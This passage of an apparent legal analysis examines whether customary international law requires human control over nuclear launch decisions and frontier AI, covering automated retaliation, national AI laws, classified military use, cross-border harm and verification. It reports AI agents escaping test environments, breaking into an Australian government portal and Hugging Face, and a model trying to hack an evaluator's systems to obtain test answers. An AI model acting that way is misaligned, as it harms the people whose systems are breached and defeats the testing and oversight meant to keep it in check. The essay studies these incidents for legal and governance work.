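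Support for the nuclear text was also qualified. Switzerland voted for it but said that it neglected the specific features of human control in the nuclear field, according to a transcript of the UN's *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Egypt complained that Mexico had given up much of the text's original ambition in order to win over the nuclear powers, which "still elected to turn their back". The Assembly put the subject back on its agenda for 2026.

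### Could nine states make a customary rule?

Customary law requires no minimum number of states, so the small number of nuclear-armed states is not a serious obstacle. Only nine states can decide how to launch a nuclear weapon, so the practice of seven would be extensive, particularly if the rest of the world accepted it. Other states also have a stake, since a mistaken launch could kill their people, and they can express a legal view by voting or protesting. North Korea and Israel might remain outside the rule as persistent objectors.

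The practice itself is much harder to establish. The relevant practice would be a state deliberately refraining from letting software decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and no other state can inspect its command systems to confirm this. Other states have also had no launch decision to observe since 1945. A foreign government therefore cannot distinguish a state that keeps humans in control from one that only claims to. Lawyers would have to follow the *Tadić* method and rely on the public record, including the American statute.

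Each state's own checks could partly make up for the lack of inspection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for the risks that AI brings. If states said publicly that they conducted such reviews because the law required them to, those statements would be better evidence of custom than another general pledge.

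Acceptance as law is the weakest part of the case. The statements refer to commitments, principles and policy, and none of those in the table cites a legal duty. In 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, urged China and Russia to match the American pledge and called human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. The Assembly also described the British and French position as a "long-standing policy" in resolution 80/23.

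These governments address customary law explicitly when they want to. At the October meeting, Israel said that the treaty banning nuclear weapons neither creates customary law nor indicates that it exists, and Pakistan said much the same. No government denied as explicitly that customary law requires human control, perhaps because nobody had claimed that it does.

The pledges probably do not bind the states that made them in the way that France's 1974 announcements about atmospheric tests bound France. Their policy language suggests that those states did not intend to be bound. The 2022 text is the best candidate because three governments undertook to do something specific, but it does not show that they meant to give other states a legal claim against them.

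The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the laws of war apply to nuclear weapons, and those laws require people to judge whether an attack is lawful. If a machine started a nuclear war on its own, no person would have made that judgment. The law therefore supports a duty to use human judgment at some stage, but it does not clearly forbid a leader from deciding in advance that a machine should retaliate under set conditions.

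A new customary rule has therefore not formed. A narrow rule that a human must make the decision to launch is within reach, because no state openly claims the right to leave that decision to a machine. Governments have yet to say that the law requires a human decision, but they could do so without revealing anything about their systems. A rule covering warning and analysis is much further away. The Lima statement does not cover these uses, and *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds limited clarity on national positions and on what "human control" means.

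### Why leaders may keep the decision anyway

A president has strong reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons even without a legal rule. A mistaken launch could destroy the president's own country, and few rulers want to give a machine, or the people who program it, that power. A rival that automates its launch decision becomes more dangerous, but copying it would only add a second machine that could fail. In Goldsmith and Posner's terms, this is a coincidence of interest.

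If that is right, the pledges describe what leaders would do anyway, and their compliance is weak evidence that the law constrains them. The restraint can then also survive secrecy. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends self-imposed limits partly because international restrictions on AI are hard to verify.

The same reasoning gives less assurance that a human duty officer will keep checking warnings. Automating that check might look like a technical improvement, and each military may fear being slower than its rival. Here the states are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and each has almost no chance of detecting whether the other has cheated.

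### Perimeter and the fear of a first strike

Leaders have less interest in reserving the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves if they expect to die before they can make it. An enemy might try a disarming first strike, which aims to destroy a country's leadership and nuclear forces before it can retaliate. A system that guarantees retaliation makes such a strike less attractive.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which went on duty in the mid-1980s. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains that it would monitor Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it would automatically pass launch authority to the lower-ranking official who operated it. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system.

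Perimeter might not have breached today's pledges, since a person still had to launch the missiles. But that person would have been a junior officer in a bunker, relying on a machine to determine that an attack had taken place and the leadership was out of contact. Fully automatic retaliation would be harder to reconcile with the pledges, though a government could argue that the leader made the human decision by switching the system on. None of the pledges specifies how long before a launch the human decision may come.

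Automatic nuclear retaliation could deter a disarming strike, but it could also start a war by accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaders see a 0.3 percent chance of a disarming strike each year, and that automation would reduce it to 0.1 percent. If an accidental war would be as bad as the strike, automation makes the country safer only if it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of accidental war. Leaders who trust their submarines to survive an attack gain little from automation. Those with a small or vulnerable arsenal may gain more, and better software would make automation look more attractive to them.

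Schwartz and Horowitz also identify an offensive use for automation. They surveyed members of the British parliament and the public about a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they intervene. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A cabinet might behave differently in a real crisis, and would also have to wonder whether the automation was a bluff. Even so, the result gives a state that wants to coerce others a reason to abandon human control.

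A state that removed human control over its nuclear weapons to deter an attack would have to announce this for the threat to work. Other governments could then protest, or the open departure from human control could help block a customary rule requiring it, as open deterrence blocked a customary ban on nuclear use.

Yet Moscow kept Perimeter secret, which removed most of its value as a deterrent. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, later explained that it was also meant to restrain the country's own leaders. If they knew that retaliation was certain, they could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching immediately. A government that automates retaliation for this reason does not need to disclose the system. The American public learned of Perimeter only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

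## Frontier AI models in public regulation and classified use

Governments have revealed much more about frontier AI than about nuclear command systems, because private companies build the models and legislatures regulate those companies in public. But governments also test, buy and use frontier models, often on secret networks. Their laws therefore show how they regulate companies but reveal very little about how they use the models themselves.

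### What the laws require of developers

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Several other governments have passed laws that overlap with it:

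| Law | Main duties on developers |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents without undue delay |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
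| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, and set up a system for responding to safety incidents |
| China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion |

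China's measures differ most from the others because they deal largely with what a chatbot may say to the public. They do not apply to a developer that offers no service to the public in China. China also issues guidance on wider dangers, and in September 2026 it released a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which updated the classification of risks and recommended countermeasures, according to Zhang (2026), *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*.

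Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, both government bodies, also test frontier models under agreements with developers, and they belong to an international network that compares methods. The British institute has reported that during a test of hacking ability, a model tried to break into the institute's systems to find the answers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. By publishing this, a state organ acknowledged something that other governments could not have observed.

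### Is the practice general?

Most of these laws impose broadly similar core duties on developers of the most capable models, who must assess severe risks in advance and report serious incidents to a public authority. Few governments have enacted such duties, but because frontier developers are based in only a few countries, the small number does not prevent a customary rule from forming.

Under the United Nations commentaries, an international organisation's practice can contribute to custom where its members have given it public powers. The European Commission alone enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it is reasonable to treat those rules as the practice of all 27 member states.

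The three American laws carry less weight than they appear to, because they are the practice of parts of one state, and the commentaries usually give more weight to a central government than to its constituent units. Here the federal government disagrees with those units. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States is specially affected, since several of the leading developers are American, and its federal government does not support a shared international duty.

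Even without that opposition, evidence of opinio juris would be missing. None of the laws in the table presents its duties as required by international law. Legislators justified them by the needs of the European market, public safety or national competitiveness. If California repealed SB 53, no foreign state would claim that its rights had been violated.

Political statements do not fill the gap. In September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They declared that AI must be "developed and used in line with international law", which confirms that existing rules apply. They also called for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. Like the votes on autonomous weapons, their call is poor evidence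 that such duties already exist.

### What the laws leave out

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same model to hospitals and to an army must meet the Act's rules, but the Act does not cover the army's use. South Korea's law exempts AI used only for defence or national security. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can join, excludes national defence and lets its parties exempt national security.

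This pattern does not appear to reflect a shared claim that governments may do as they like with frontier AI. The AI Act's preamble explains the military exclusion partly by describing public international law as the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in military and defence activities. The Council of Europe's convention also exempts security activities on the understanding that they comply with international law. These governments have therefore left military AI to international law, while keeping secret most of the conduct from which new customary rules could form.

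### When company conduct matters

Companies' conduct is not state practice, but under the International Law Commission's conclusion 4(3) it can be indirectly relevant when states endorse it or react to it.

Even if every leading developer kept its most dangerous AI model off the market for a year, that would not be evidence of a customary ban on release. The companies might fear lawsuits or want to keep an advantage. If several governments ordered them to hold the models back, those orders would count as state practice, and a lawyer could then ask why the governments gave them.

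Company safety policies show how private conduct can lead to public law. In 2023, some developers began publishing policies on how they would handle dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies voluntarily committed to publish such policies. California then required large developers to publish them. Of these steps, only the California statute counts as state practice. What a company writes in its policy remains its own conduct, even when a law requires it to publish one.

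The Paris Call for AI safety and security, of 9 November 2026, combines commitments by public and private actors. Six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four non-governmental organisations signed it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The declaration remained open for signature, and the version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but lists only nine companies. Neither list includes the United States or China.

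Only the states' signatures can count towards custom. The developers promise to build in ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, but this would add to state practice only if a government made it a condition of doing business.

The states' own commitments are cautious. They agree to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of evaluations and to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. They "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. The signatories refer to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, not to a standard that international law already imposes. The text contains no commitment on governments' military or intelligence use. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth.

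### What is known about classified use

Most of the public evidence about governments' own use of frontier models comes from the United States, which announces contracts and policies that other powers would probably keep secret. This may make American use look more exceptional than it is.

| Activity | What is public | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Classified testing | A 2024 presidential memorandum ordered agencies to develop tests for cyber and nuclear dangers. The NNSA has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting. | The detailed results, and whether a bad result would stop a government from using a model |
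| Defence contracts | In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. | Most of the tasks, and how much officers rely on the answers |
| Special versions | In 2025 Anthropic announced models for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. | How these versions behave in operations |
| Chinese military research | In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with military ties had built a tool on Meta's Llama model. | Whether the armed forces use the tool, and under what rules |

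Public tests of a commercial model do not show how a modified version behaves on a secret network with different safeguards. This weakens any argument, whether from a government or from outsiders, that the tests are evidence the government uses safe systems.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made some contract terms public. In February 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The order and the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" are both state practice of a kind, but neither shows what the government thought international law permitted.

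OpenAI then published part of its own agreement with the department. The agreement allowed all lawful uses but barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. States disagree about when international law requires human control, so a contract that forbids whatever the law forbids gives other governments no view on that question to accept or reject.

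The 2024 memorandum also required agencies to keep annual inventories of national security AI with a high impact on rights and safety. Patel (2025) points out in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that it made no provision for publishing them. An unpublished inventory may help the government's inspectors and lawyers, but it does not contribute to customary international law.

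### Existing custom on cross-border harm

A state that wants protection from another country's AI can invoke existing international law. The *Corfu Channel* case arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The court found Albania liable because it must have known of the mines and had not warned approaching ships.

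The judgment is also useful where evidence is secret. Britain could not prove directly that Albania knew of the mines, since Albania controlled the coast. The court therefore allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. But secrecy also protected Britain, because the court declined to draw conclusions against it from its refusal to produce certain naval orders.

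The court gave its fullest recent account of the duty to prevent cross-border harm in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which confirmed that custom requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state must take appropriate measures but need not guarantee success. Which measures are appropriate depends on the state's capabilities, the available science and the relevant international standards, which may include non-binding ones. A state may not use incomplete science as a reason to ignore plausible signs of danger.

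Two parts of this reasoning apply to frontier AI. First, a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies even though the companies' conduct is not its own. Second, if non-binding standards help define reasonable care, the Paris Call and the incident-reporting laws could affect what due diligence requires without becoming custom themselves.

The comparison is limited because the climate opinion concerns the environment, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only harm caused through physical consequences. Britain, the United States and Israel doubt that customary law yet imposes a general duty to police harmful cyber operations. A Just Security article says only that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise due diligence over AI agents developed or deployed on their territory. The case for such a duty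 is strongest for serious physical damage, such as an agent disabling a foreign power grid, and weaker for stolen data.

### The escaped agents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how the duty might work. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. In July about 700 OpenAI agents left their test environments and took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*.

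The Australian case also shows how long a victim may remain unaware. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the June incident internally by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September. It told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days later.

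Governments reacted publicly, but mostly to the companies:

- Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Australia set up a taskforce, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.
- The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and was preparing formal investigations in early December. Some legal experts doubt that the AI Act reaches the incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research.
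- More than a dozen American state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).
- China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

None of these reactions included an accusation that the United States had breached a duty to another state. They are good evidence that governments regard such incidents as serious, but weak evidence of what governments think customary law requires. According to Xinhua, Russia told the Security Council that humans must control AI, but that each state should decide on its own controls. That position is closer to rejecting a common standard than to supporting one.

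A legal claim by Australia would have faced several difficulties. OpenAI is a private company, so its agent's intrusion was not an act of the United States unless American officials had directed or adopted it. Australia would have had to show that the United States failed to take reasonable care, that the rule covers this kind of harm and that the harm was significant. It would also have had to show what American officials knew or should have foreseen in June. This will be easier to prove in a future case, because governments that host frontier developers can no longer plausibly claim they were unaware of the risk.

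A duty to warn is the most persuasive part of the argument. In its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. If officials learn that an agent developed in their country has entered a foreign government's system, they can warn that government without revealing how the model works. California's law requires reports to a state emergency office, but not to foreign victims.

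If the agent had escaped from a government's own classified laboratory, its intrusion would be much easier to attribute to the state. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* also considers responsibility before deployment, when a state develops or acquires a system without ensuring that it complies with the law. Secrecy would not remove that responsibility, but it could prevent the victim from ever learning whom to hold responsible.

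### Could other states check?

Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that states might monitor it from outside. The threshold in California's law is 10²⁶ calculations. A chip common in 2024 might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A thousand of these chips would need about eight years to reach the threshold, while a hundred thousand would reach it in about a month and draw well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city.

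A secret training project on that scale would be hard to hide completely. Other states could look for large chip purchases, new power lines and cooling equipment. Luo (2026) adds that cloud companies can identify customers, keep records and restrict access, so a state could use them to meet its duty of due diligence. The companies themselves would not owe that duty under international law.

Using a finished model is much easier to conceal. Once trained, it may run on a few servers in an ordinary government building. The three main methods of checking would therefore reveal different things:

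| Method | What other states could learn | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power a government could have | Smuggled chips, or what anyone does with the others |
| Data-centre monitoring | That a very large training run is probably under way | The model's purpose, or how officials later use it |
| Confidential inspection | Whether one site or system follows agreed procedures | Undeclared sites, or later changes to the software |

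To help inspectors, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The owner would later describe the training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of it to check whether the results matched the snapshots. This could expose a false account of a large training run without making the model public. It would not work for chips the owner never declared, and a military would still have to let inspectors or their equipment near its secrets.

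Such checks have some political support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the Security Council that states create ways to assess frontier capabilities and verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The 20 governments in the September call wanted to explore an international institution that could "enable verification".

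In the model of secret breaches, these methods raise the probability of detecting breaches of a ban on very large training runs, perhaps enough to make such a ban enforceable. They barely change that probability for a rule on how an intelligence analyst uses a model's answer. If inspectors confirmed that a military tests every model before use, the states receiving their report would know about the practice but not whether the military felt legally bound to test. Patel suggests that agencies publish unclassified summaries of their AI inventories. A government could state in such a summary which rules of international law it applies to each kind of use, without identifying the model or the operation.
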